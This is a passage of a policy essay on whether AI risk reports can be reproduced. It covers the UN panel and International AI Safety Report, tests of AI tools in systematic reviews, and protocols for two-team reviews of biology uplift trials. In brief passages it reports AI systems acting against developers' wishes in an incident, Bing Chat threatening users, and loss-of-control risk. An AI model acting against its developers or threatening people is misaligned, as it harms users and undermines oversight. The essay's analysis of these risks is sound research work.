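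The critics' argument about liability is stronger. A company can be responsible for an unsafe test even if nobody yet understands why its model behaved as it did. A panel with more lawyers and security engineers might have built the brief around that point, using the same incident as evidence. But the evidence doesn't support the critics' claim that this was "not a case of misalignment". Most researchers use the term to mean roughly that a system has a goal that leads it to act against its developers' wishes, even when the developers chose that goal carelessly.

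In one respect the September brief is better than the July report, in which the Panel warned of catastrophic outcomes without saying how far experts disagreed about them. According to passages quoted by Tucker and colleagues, the brief reports that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss these outcomes as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists. Another panel could probably reproduce that statement, because it describes the disagreement instead of averaging it. Tucker and colleagues object that it presents a contested scenario from a supposedly neutral position.

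### Where the reports reach policymakers

Governments and UN bodies clearly receive these reports. It's much harder to show that the reports change what governments do.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said its July report was meant to give governments a common scientific starting point at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel published it on 1 July, so delegates had five days to read it. This shows how the report could reach policymakers, but not that anyone changed position because of it.

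Some official bodies have cited or discussed the reports. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board lists the 2025 safety report among the additional resources in a brief on AI deception. Lebanon's human rights commission published an article on the September brief within two weeks, *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), and drew lessons from it for human rights. Listing a report as a resource is a weak form of influence, and publishing an article about one falls short of changing a law or a budget.

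Ministers have also discussed the safety report in public. dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) summarises a February 2026 session with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio told them that autonomous agents were a key emerging risk. In May, Singapore hosted a scientific meeting that led to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which updates an earlier list of priorities partly because companies were deploying more capable agents.

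By spring 2026 anyone who followed AI would have put agents on such a list, so their inclusion doesn't show that the two are connected. The older link is better documented. The 2025 Singapore Consensus states that it builds on the International AI Safety Report, and the 2026 version builds on the 2025 one. The safety report therefore contributed to an official list of research priorities, though we can't say which items would be missing without it.

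The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a harder case. The code, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks that companies who sign its safety chapter must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

All four risks named in the EU's code correspond to sections of the safety report, but the dates weaken the case that the report influenced the code. Only the 2025 edition could have done so, because the 2026 edition came out seven months after the code. The four risks make up 31% of the 13 covered in the 2025 edition and 50% of the eight covered in the 2026 edition, so the overlap grew after the EU had written its list. Either document could have influenced the other, or both could reflect the same discussion.

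A common origin seems the most likely explanation. The Bletchley Declaration emphasised misuse, cybersecurity and control in 2023. The AI Act became law in 2024, before the first full edition of the safety report existed, and its preamble already mentions weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and disinformation. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code. The report may have strengthened the case for these four risks, but the match between the lists doesn't show that it did.

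The lists also use the same words for different things. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for the effects of widespread AI use on society, including effects on jobs and human autonomy. They note that the EU uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The EU's four systemic risks include neither jobs nor human autonomy. An official who compared what each document calls "systemic risks" would find no match, although the two lists have four risks in common.

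The UN Panel's priorities fit the code less well. Its report gives a lot of space to child safety, discrimination, languages that AI serves badly and the concentration of power. None of these is on the code's short list, though the code does require companies to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A government that took its priorities from the UN report would probably want a longer list than the EU's.

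Bengio's advocacy makes influence even harder to trace. Two days after the September brief came out, he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit catastrophic risks and called for a licensing system for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The brief contains no recommendations. If a country introduced licensing next year, it might be following Bengio's advice rather than the Panel's findings, and some of the other 39 members might not support that advice.

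### Why this comparison is not a replication

Nobody seems to have published an independent repeat of an AI risk synthesis, either by following the original method or by answering the same question from scratch, though one may exist under another name. Neither of the two international reports comes with a method that a second team could follow. When the July report came out, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described its findings as "independently verified", according to a United Nations press release. Independent experts did assemble the evidence, but that is different from having a second group check whether it would reach the same conclusions.

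Comparing the February and July reports is a poor substitute for such a check. The reports addressed different questions and had different cut-off dates, which makes disagreement more likely. They also shared some authors, and the second group had read the first group's report, which makes agreement more likely. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we can't correct for them.

Comparing only the subjects that both reports cover also leaves out the biggest differences, which are the subjects that only one group thought worth including, such as child safety. Sorting the differences by cause takes judgement, so another reader might attribute the disagreement over manipulation to different sources rather than different emphasis. There is no kappa to show how often two readers would agree.

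Four claims are also too few to estimate precisely how often the reports conflict. If we count manipulation as the one real conflict, one in four would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 70%, even if the four risks had been a random sample from two independent reports.

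## Reviews carried out with AI tools

A medical systematic review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*, a New Republic article based on interviews with reviewers. Developers of newer AI tools hope to cut that to hours. A government could then cheaply commission several syntheses of the same AI risks, but the extra ones would add little information if the tools all made the same mistakes.

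Reviewers already use AI tools simpler than language models to sort records so that those most likely to be relevant come first, as Slattery's team did for the AI Risk Repository, but people still make every decision. Tools built on language models can now carry out the review steps, and some produce a summary with sources from a typed question.

| Step | What the model does | What researchers measure | Errors in tests published by January 2025 |
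|---|---|---|---|
| Search | writes search terms for databases | share of known relevant studies that the search misses | 68% to 96% |
| Screening | accepts or rejects titles and abstracts | wrong decisions, compared with human reviewers | 8% to 71% |
| Extraction | copies results and study details | wrong or missing items, compared with human extraction | 4% to 31% |
| Bias rating | rates how far a study's design could distort its result | ratings that differ from human ones | 10% to 15% for randomised trials, 40% to 56% for observational studies |
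| Drafting | summarises the evidence in prose | no standard measure | not tested |

These error rates come from only three to seven tests per step, all of models that are long out of date. Today's models would probably do better. The pattern is still informative, because the tested models did much worse on observational studies than on randomised trials, and most evidence on AI risk does not come from randomised trials.

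The screening figures are also easy to misread. If 10 of 1,000 records are relevant, a model that rejects everything has an error rate of only 1%, but it misses every relevant study. A model that accepts all 10 relevant records and 200 irrelevant ones has an error rate of 20%. The second model is far more useful, because people can remove the irrelevant records later but will never see the relevant studies that the first model rejected.

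There is less evidence on drafting. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This is one employer's standard, but Epoch's staff spend much of their time gathering and analysing evidence about AI, which is fairly close to writing an AI risk synthesis.

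### Why published tests conflict

Most recent tests concern rating the risk of bias in studies, which is slow work. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* that even experts' ratings are inconsistent. Some teams have reported excellent agreement between models and people, while others have reported poor agreement.

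Researchers at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health suggest one reason in *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*. Few of these teams set their methods in advance, so some may have adjusted them after seeing the results. This can inflate accuracy scores substantially. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 50 trials, and each has a 70% chance of matching the human rating on any trial. The best prompt would score a little over 80% by luck, or somewhat less if the prompts tend to fail on the same trials.

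The Norwegian team planned to avoid this by splitting its sample of 100 trials, each from a different review by Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical reviews. It would use 25 trials to find the best prompt, then test only that prompt on the other 75.

Tests of AI tools also need a fair human comparison. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with two sets of human ratings of the same 50 trials, one from the original review authors and one from a new panel. This design can show whether the model disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another.

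Slow publication is another problem. Lai, Lin and Liu finished testing models on 29 trials in February 2025 but published the results 19 months later, in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (2026). Nyrhi and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2025 and published in March 2026. Review teams will usually have to test a current model on their own material to find out how well it performs.

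### Consistent models that disagree with people

Wang, Murad and Rajjo used 171 non-randomised studies to test whether AI models gave the same answer twice and whether their answers were right. Two independent human teams had already rated the studies with ROBINS-I, a standard tool that covers several sources of bias, such as how researchers selected participants and measured outcomes. Claude, Gemini and GPT each rated every study twice.

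| Model | Same rating on both runs, by source of bias | Match with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.5% to 98.0% | 14.4% to 68.5% |
| Gemini | 76.7% to 100% | 40.0% on the overall rating |
| GPT | 70.9% to 95.6% | 23.0% on the overall rating |

Claude was very consistent but often disagreed with the human reviewers. Gemini came closest to them, matching 79.6% of their ratings on whether participants had received the intended treatment, but only 40.0% of their overall ratings. GPT matched 23.0% of the overall ratings, which is no better than picking at random among the tool's four main levels of risk, which would match about 25%.

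Wang and colleagues used only ratings on which the two human teams agreed, so hard cases that divide human experts can't explain these results. They also left out cases where a model gave different answers between runs, which probably made the models look better. They report chance-corrected scores too, but a few of these are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible under the usual formula, so the percentages are safer to rely on. They conclude that off-the-shelf models cannot yet do this task reliably.

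These figures don't show how often the models agreed with one another. If two models matched the human rating on 40 and 23 of 100 studies, roughly as Gemini and GPT did, they could agree with each other on none of the studies or on as many as 83, including 60 where both were wrong. Using a second model to check the first therefore requires measuring their agreement separately and finding out how much of it consists of shared mistakes.

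Models are not always consistent either. The New Republic reports that in several studies, AI tools returned different sets of papers when asked the same question at different times, and that small changes in wording can also change the results. Yet when the article's author asked one tool several times, in different words, whether vaccines cause autism, it always answered that studies had found no link. This is only one example, and the evidence on that question is overwhelming. Answers about loss of control over AI, where the evidence is thin and disputed, would probably vary more.

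### When every team uses the same model

Researchers can often make a model's output more repeatable by fixing its version, settings and instructions. This would make AI-assisted reviews look more reproducible, but not more accurate. If five teams use the same model with similar prompts, and the model classifies "we could not rule out an effect" as evidence of an effect, all five reviews will contain the error. The five matching reports would make a reader more confident in the mistake, even though five reports with nearly identical errors count as little more than one under the effective-number formula given earlier.

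A model can still be useful alongside a person, as long as the two tend to miss different studies. Flemyng and colleagues (2025), writing for four organisations that publish reviews, put the risk that a single human screener wrongly rejects a relevant study at about 13%, and suggest using AI as a second screener. Suppose a model misses 20% of relevant studies, and people read anything that either screener accepts. If the errors are independent, the pair will miss 0.13 × 0.20, or 2.6%. But badly written abstracts may confuse both. If the model misses half the studies that the person misses, the pair will miss 6.5%. That is half the risk with one person screening alone, whereas a second copy of the same model would catch very little that the first had missed.

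Tools can also share gaps in their sources. A librarian told The New Republic that AI search tools give users a false sense of having searched everything, because the tools lack access to some databases. This is probably less serious for AI risk than for medicine, since so much of the AI literature is free online, but two teams using the same tool would still miss the same papers.

Models from different companies should be more independent than copies of one model, and AI agents in many-analyst experiments reached different results when the organisers changed the model. But models from different companies can still share habits, and some of the clearest signs of this come from tests of judgement.

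### Judging research proposals

The later stages of an AI risk synthesis depend on judgement about what matters, which is harder to test than extraction. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a related skill, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. They built the test as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each one.
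3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

Researchers from outside the discussion agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

The 77% figure applies to unusually clear cases. Before any discussion, researchers choosing between proposals for the same question agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher was strongly confident. This should concern anyone who relies on a small expert panel, since two panels could each reach a firm view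 through discussion and still disagree.

The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, plus an hour of discussion. A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. With more time, the researchers might have agreed more often.

The models' scores are also uncertain, because with only 92 pairs each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had been guessing, the best would have scored about 60% by luck. Fable 5 probably has some real skill, though, because it improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer and showed a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) have built a larger test of whether models can judge the soundness of a research plan, using 1,099 real proposals,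 which cuts the margin of error to about 3 points.

Strong general ability doesn't seem to guarantee agreement with experts. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on TASTE.

Several models often focused on how well a proposal answered its original question, even though the instructions given to both raters and models said not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. A second model with the same biases would not catch these errors.

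*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between directions for future research in 80 comparisons drawn from 19 machine learning papers. Some choices changed from one presentation to another, while others consistently differed from what the human authors had proposed. These consistent differences often favoured scaling up or generalising the earlier result. A team could average out the unstable choices by asking several times, but this would not remove the consistent differences.

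Nobody had carried out the proposals in TASTE, however, so the models may have been right in some cases where they disagreed with experts. Governments face the same problem with AI risk, because they must set priorities before they know which risks will do the most harm. For now, they can compare a model's ranking only with the opinions of experts, who often disagree with each other.

### Who answers for the result

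Under the joint position by Flemyng and colleagues, human authors are responsible for everything in an AI-assisted review, including the decision to use AI. The position applies to reviews published with Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Authors may use AI if they can show that it won't weaken the review's methods, and people must oversee the AI.

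They must also disclose any AI use that makes or suggests a judgement. This covers decisions on which studies to include, bias ratings, extraction, and drafting text about the strength of the evidence, but generally not corrections to spelling or grammar. The authors should report:

- the tool's name and version, and when they used it
- which parts of the review it affected
- why it was suitable, with evidence from tests
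- their own financial and other interests in the tool, and who funds it
- its limitations and possible biases

Where practical, review teams should also publish their prompts and the model's outputs. This would help a second team more than the version number alone, because the company may have withdrawn the model by then.

Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, complained to The New Republic that the guidance sets out what people should do but not how. Flemyng told the same magazine that "we don't have the evidence base for a blanket roll-out" of any of these tools. The joint position also doesn't cover the two international AI reports, because none of the four organisations publishes them.

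Disclosure of interests matters more for AI risk than for most medical topics. A report drafted with Claude, GPT or Gemini uses a product of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to summarise evidence about the dangers of that company's products. Authors with no ties to the company could honestly declare no interests and still publish a summary that favours it. This could happen without the company intending it, because its model might have learned to describe the company's safety tests in the company's own terms.

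Choosing another model doesn't fully solve the problem of favouritism, because every leading model comes from a company with a stake in how governments rank AI risks. A review team could at least check for it by giving the model the same evidence twice, with the companies' names swapped the second time, and comparing the summaries.

Tests of the models can have the same conflict of interest. TASTE came from an Anthropic programme, an Anthropic model wrote the proposals, and another Anthropic model scored highest. But the researchers whose choices determined the scores were from outside programmes, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored near chance, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

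## Protocols that make a synthesis depend less on its authors

A synthesis depends less on its authors when they commit to their choices early and publish them, whether people or AI models do the work. Most of the remedies that reviewers use take little work, but they mainly let readers see the authors' choices. Having a second team repeat the synthesis is the most direct way to find out whether other choices would have changed the conclusion, but it takes far more work.

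### Fixing the rules before the work starts

A team registers its question and inclusion criteria by publishing them, with a date, before it starts searching for studies. It can still change them later, but readers can see what changed. This guards against authors adjusting either one, perhaps without noticing, to suit the studies they have found.

Registration matters a good deal in reading the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks. Half had the internet, and the other half had AI models as well. The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it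 (6.6%). On one core task, though, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Without registration, authors who wanted to show a danger could have presented that task as the main result.

Registration doesn't make two teams choose the same criteria. Both teams in the rhBMP-2 comparison registered protocols and still analysed the operations differently. According to Low and colleagues, their public entries left out the detailed methods of analysis, so readers couldn't check whether either team had changed its approach. Registration takes little time, since both teams registered within three months of receiving the data.

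Two checklists cover the search. PRISMA 2020 covers the reporting of a whole review, and PRISMA-S, a 16-item extension, covers search details such as the platform, exact terms, limits and dates. Nobody could repeat most of the searches in Rethlefsen's sample without guesswork, because such details were missing. The EQUATOR Network's *The PRISMA 2020 reporting checklist* is for checking that readers can understand and use a review, so a poor search can pass if the authors describe it properly. Full reporting takes little time if the searchers save each query as they run it. For AI risks, they should also log web searches and experts' recommendations, because nobody can rerun these later.

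A review often contains several analyses, and the review's overall criteria may not settle which studies belong in each one. *Development of the InSynQ checklist* describes a tool for stating the question and criteria of every analysis separately. Cochrane's editor-in-chief endorsed the tool in May 2023 as an optional resource, according to the organization's *A new checklist for developing and reporting the questions addressed*.

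Authors also need a rule for choosing among a single study's results. For the task on which AI users did better, Hong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.059 for everyone who started the trial and 0.025 for people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit. A two-sided test, which also looks for worse performance with AI, would give about 0.05 for the regular attenders. Two reviewers acting in good faith could therefore disagree about whether to record a significant effect. A rule such as "use the registered main outcome, for everyone who started" would settle this and take minutes to write. No one seems to have tested whether InSynQ or rules of this kind make reviews easier to reproduce, although missing instructions of this sort caused some of the differences in REPRISE.

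### Screening everything twice

Two people who screen studies separately miss fewer relevant ones than one person does. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant abstracts and pairs missed 2.5%. The second screener therefore also missed about a fifth (2.5 / 13.4) of the abstracts the first one missed.

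Other estimates are lower but vary widely. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed earlier comparisons and found that single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from 0 to 58%. It's less clear how often the missing studies affect a review's conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one test in which no conclusions changed and another in which single screening substantially changed them in three of six cases.

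Single screening takes about 60% less time than double screening, so a job that takes one person 100 hours would take a pair about 250 hours in total. Some teams therefore double-screen only a sample and report the agreement. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* objects that if two people screen half of 1,000 articles and agree on 90% of them, the review could miss up to 50 eligible articles in the other half. That is the worst case, because many disputed articles would be irrelevant and the lone screener would keep some of the eligible ones.

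*Paper 2*, a guide to rapid reviews, recommends that a second person check every record the first rejects. This protects against losing relevant studies but saves little time when most records are irrelevant. If the first screener accepts 50 of 1,000 records, the second still has to read 950. Whichever approach a team takes, it should publish its kappa and the counts used to calculate it.

### Publishing the data and the disagreements

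Item 27 of the PRISMA 2020 checklist (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) covers whether authors have made their extraction forms, extracted data and code public. An AI report could also list each source its authors excluded and why. Neither international report does this.

A second analysis of the biology trial illustrates the value of detailed records. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as passing one planning step. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. Bad advice from the models may therefore explain more of the failures, and a lack of manual skill less, than the first count suggested.

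Such records may contain hazardous details or company secrets, so authors can't always publish them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for such material. Navaie also checked ten AI alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an audit or an outside test of its main claim. Navaie was the only coder, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

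Where a synthesis depends on expert judgement, the organisers can record each expert's probability before and after discussion and publish both sets with code numbers in place of names. Readers can then combine the answers themselves and see how much discussion changed them. The organisers of the biology trial collected forecasts in advance, and one of them reports in an account published by METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters. Several people then lowered their estimates of the risk. Without recorded forecasts, many of them might have remembered expecting the result all along. However, there is little evidence that structured methods make two panels agree. In the TASTE experiment, discussion didn't improve overall agreement.

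Authors with numerical evidence can report a multiverse analysis, which adds perhaps a few days' work once the code exists. Hong and colleagues fitted several statistical models to their pooled results. The overall estimates were similar, but those for individual tasks differed, so the task-level estimates deserve less trust. A narrative assessment could include a rough version by stating which headline findings would change under another reasonable inclusion rule.

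Recording dissent takes a few lines and shows readers where agreed wording hides a disagreement. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that Ireland's representative on the advisory panel for the 2024 interim safety report objected that its general tone was "excessively negative". Readers can't do much with an objection to the tone of an entire report, so a dissenting expert should identify the sentence they dispute, suggest another wording and cite the evidence for it.

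### Second teams and opponents

The rhBMP-2 project is a good model for commissioning two teams. The organisers consulted both teams before setting one list of research aims. A coordinator then kept the teams apart and passed their questions to the manufacturer, so neither dealt with it directly. Each draft had its own peer reviewers, who saw only that draft before publication.

This arrangement tests the search, selection, analysis and judgement together, and costs roughly twice as much as one review. It can't catch errors in the data that both teams receive. As a single comparison, it also can't show how often two good teams disagree. Low and colleagues think a second analysis was worthwhile even where the results were similar, because it showed that more than one reading of the data was reasonable.

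In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what would count against each side. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising above that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth of people.

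They had data that could settle the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics and worriers had no such data about catastrophes later this century, and neither group changed its views much. Such a collaboration may still be useful if the two sides can name evidence that could emerge in the next few years and would change their minds.

### A protocol for one question

If a government asks whether access to a current AI model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous biological task, the answer depends heavily on what researchers measure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with or without AI. Their result was very different from the laboratory trial's.

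| What researchers measured | With AI, relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| finishing all three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.79 times | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| success on a "typical" laboratory task, estimated afterwards from pooled data (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| accuracy on computer-based problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.16 times | 2.63 to 6.87 |

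One team could answer "no clear effect" and another "a fourfold increase" without either making a mistake, because they estimated different quantities. The government therefore has to specify which quantity it wants. It could ask for the percentage of novices who complete the whole task by hand within eight weeks using AI and the internet, minus the percentage who do so using the internet alone. It should also specify whether the models have their safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety classifiers turned off. Researchers can ethically test only harmless stand-ins for a dangerous task, so both teams would have to judge how well the stand-ins represent it.

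**Cut-off date.** Both teams would use evidence published by 31 December 2026, and "current" would mean the best model available to the public on that day. The largest laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so the teams would have to give separate answers for the models that researchers have tested and for current models.

**Sources admitted.** Both teams would accept any controlled comparison of novices with and without AI, including preprints and company reports. Hands-on trials would count as direct evidence, and tests of knowledge or planning as indirect evidence. This rule would exclude the trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compared ten people using a new model, Beam, with ten using another model, Kimi K3, but had no group without AI. Without that group, the trial can't show that neither model materially helps novices, as the developers conclude.

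The review teams would still have plenty of discretion over how to weigh the studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a trial with 527 teams and 67 experts, in which biological threats were the least concerning of the four kinds tested. It also lists earlier laboratory trials with only eight or ten participants. A reviewer who weighted studies by size would rely mostly on the new trial, while one who preferred hands-on work would rely mainly on Hong and colleagues.

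For each study, both teams would extract the figures that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends: how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together, with ratios and confidence intervals. The figure for AI alone matters because Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices using them. Novices who learned to use the models well might therefore gain more than those in the trials did.

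**Two blinded teams** would each write and register their own methods, and only the coordinator would speak to both. Nobody who had worked on an eligible study could join, which would limit who could take part in such a small field. For example, staff of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped write both the computer-based study and the second analysis of the laboratory trial.

**Comparing the verdicts.** *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed, but two teams could both use that word while expecting very different effects. Each team would instead give a best estimate, with an interval, of how much the tested models change the completion rate, and a probability that current models raise it by at least 15 percentage points. METR uses 15 points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find.

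The coordinator would compare the probabilities as odds and count the teams as disagreeing if one team's odds were more than three times the other's. Comparing labels would work badly. If "unlikely" meant less than 10%, verdicts of 8% and 12% would get different labels although their odds differ by a factor of only 1.6, while 11% and 45% would get the same label although their odds differ by a factor of more than six. The limit of three is arbitrary, so the government should set it before either team starts.

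**Publishing disagreement.** The rules could be:

1. Both reports come out on the same day, and neither team may change its verdict after seeing the other's.
2. An independent security reviewer removes hazardous details from both reports by the same standard.
3. Any official summary gives both verdicts in its opening paragraph, without averaging them.
4. If the teams disagree, they have six weeks to find out why. Each repeats its analysis with the other's studies, then with the other's weighting.
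5. They publish a joint note on the causes and on what evidence would settle the matter.

Suppose one team gives 10% and the other 40%, a sixfold difference in odds. The more worried team might have relied on the finding by Rodriguez and colleagues that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the trial. If that team still gave about 40% after adopting the other team's list of studies, the teams would be disagreeing about how far to extrapolate from old models, which a trial with newer models could settle.

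The rhBMP-2 teams received their data in early December 2011, delivered drafts in mid-August 2012 and published in June 2013. At that pace, the government would have drafts after about eight months and journal articles after eighteen. Published staffing figures are scarcer, but if each team had five people working half-time for eight months, the two teams would need 40 person-months, plus about five for the coordinator. METR puts the laboratory trial at four people for more than a year, or at least 48 person-months, and $1.9 million. The two reviews together would therefore take about as much staff time as the trial, which is the most important part of the evidence under review.

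### What a fast report can use

The UN Panel had three months for its first report, too little time for two full reviews. Medical reviewers face similar deadlines. *Paper 2* reports that up to 40% of rapid reviews use a single researcher at each stage, and that in some of the others a second person checks a sample.

An AI panel could limit duplication to its headline findings. After the draft is finished, a coordinator could pick eight of, say, 40 findings at random and send each one, phrased as a question, to a pair of outside experts who haven't seen the draft. The random choice matters because authors would tend to offer their safest findings. If each pair needed two weeks per question, the check would take about eight person-months, and four pairs could finish in a month. It would be encouraging if the experts' answers matched all eight findings, but as many as 11 of the 40 could still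 fail the same check.

Another option is a living review, in which the authors keep the question, search and extraction table open and add new studies on a schedule. METR's post proposes a new laboratory trial about every six months, because four frontier models came out while the first trial was running. A living review could add each result within weeks. The International AI Safety Report moved in this direction in autumn 2025, when its writers published two short updates between full editions.

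Frequent updates can make false positives more likely. If there is no effect and authors test for one at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, they have about a 14% chance of at least one false positive. They can prevent this increase by setting a stricter threshold for each update. They also need a dated log of changes to the rules, and an outsider should occasionally repeat the selection, since a team that updates its own review tends to repeat its own mistakes.

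### Objections to strict protocols

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments demand too much evidence before regulating, they will neglect some risks and make evidence harder to collect. Defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. AI companies also control much of the relevant data. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before leave little evidence, even if nobody hides it.

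A protocol for describing the evidence doesn't have to set a standard for acting on it. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would fully prevent a harm of 20 units. It is worth paying for if the harm is more than 5% likely, so two reports that put the likelihood at 10% and 40% would lead to the same decision. A government could act as soon as it received them, or earlier. METR's post also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

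The objection still matters in practice. Many people would read "no significant difference" as "no danger", although the trial's main result is compatible with AI more than doubling the chance of completion. The part about data is harder to answer, because two teams that depend on documents a company has chosen to release may agree and both be misled. The teams could at least publish what they requested and who refused. Casper and colleagues would go further and have governments require more disclosure without waiting for strong proof of harm.

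Uniform methods can also spread a single mistake to every team. If all teams had to use the registered main outcome, they would all report that AI made no difference in the laboratory trial. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, so that outcome could hardly have detected a modest benefit. The worked protocol therefore fixes the question, the date, the eligible sources and the form of the verdict, but lets each team choose how to search for and weigh the evidence.

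Much of the case for some AI risks consists of argument. No trial can measure the chance that a future system escapes human control, but two teams can still write out the steps of an argument and put a probability on each. If one team gives three steps 80%, 50% and 30%, and the other gives them 80%, 50% and 90%, the products are 12% and 36%, and the teams disagree only about the last step. However, people who break an argument into steps often forget other routes to the same outcome, which makes the product too low. Each team should therefore also give an overall probability and explain any gap between it and the product.

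### Proposals for organising AI panels

After a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues recommended two complementary reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. Independent scientists would produce a narrower report on advanced AI each year. Pouget and colleagues suggested the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council as possible hosts for the annual report.

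Governments now have two reports, but the UN's is annual and needs no government approval. The proposal by Pouget and colleagues was mainly about speed and political support. It would do little for reproducibility, because reports with different scopes can't be used to check each other's conclusions. They also suggest that the two bodies share advisers, experts or staff, which would make any agreement between their reports less informative.

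*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), also from the Oxford initiative, would have a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the annual report and a council of 40 governments approve it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40. Four working groups would issue updates every six months. The experts would include all credible positions on an issue, so readers could see the range of views even if the panel's membership favoured one side. However, the proposal gives the experts no test for deciding which positions are credible.

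With the voting rule, readers would at least know how much support a change needed, which the UN Panel has not told them. But the rule would also let governments rewrite scientific findings, and a council with different members might rewrite them differently.

Rishi Bommasani, who later helped write the 2026 safety report, argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) that the largest AI research conference should be responsible for forming a consensus. Bommasani notes that more than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. A process open to all of them would depend less on whom a chair chooses. It would still draw mostly on AI researchers, and the conference relies heavily on AI companies for money. Bommasani acknowledges the companies' influence but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage it.

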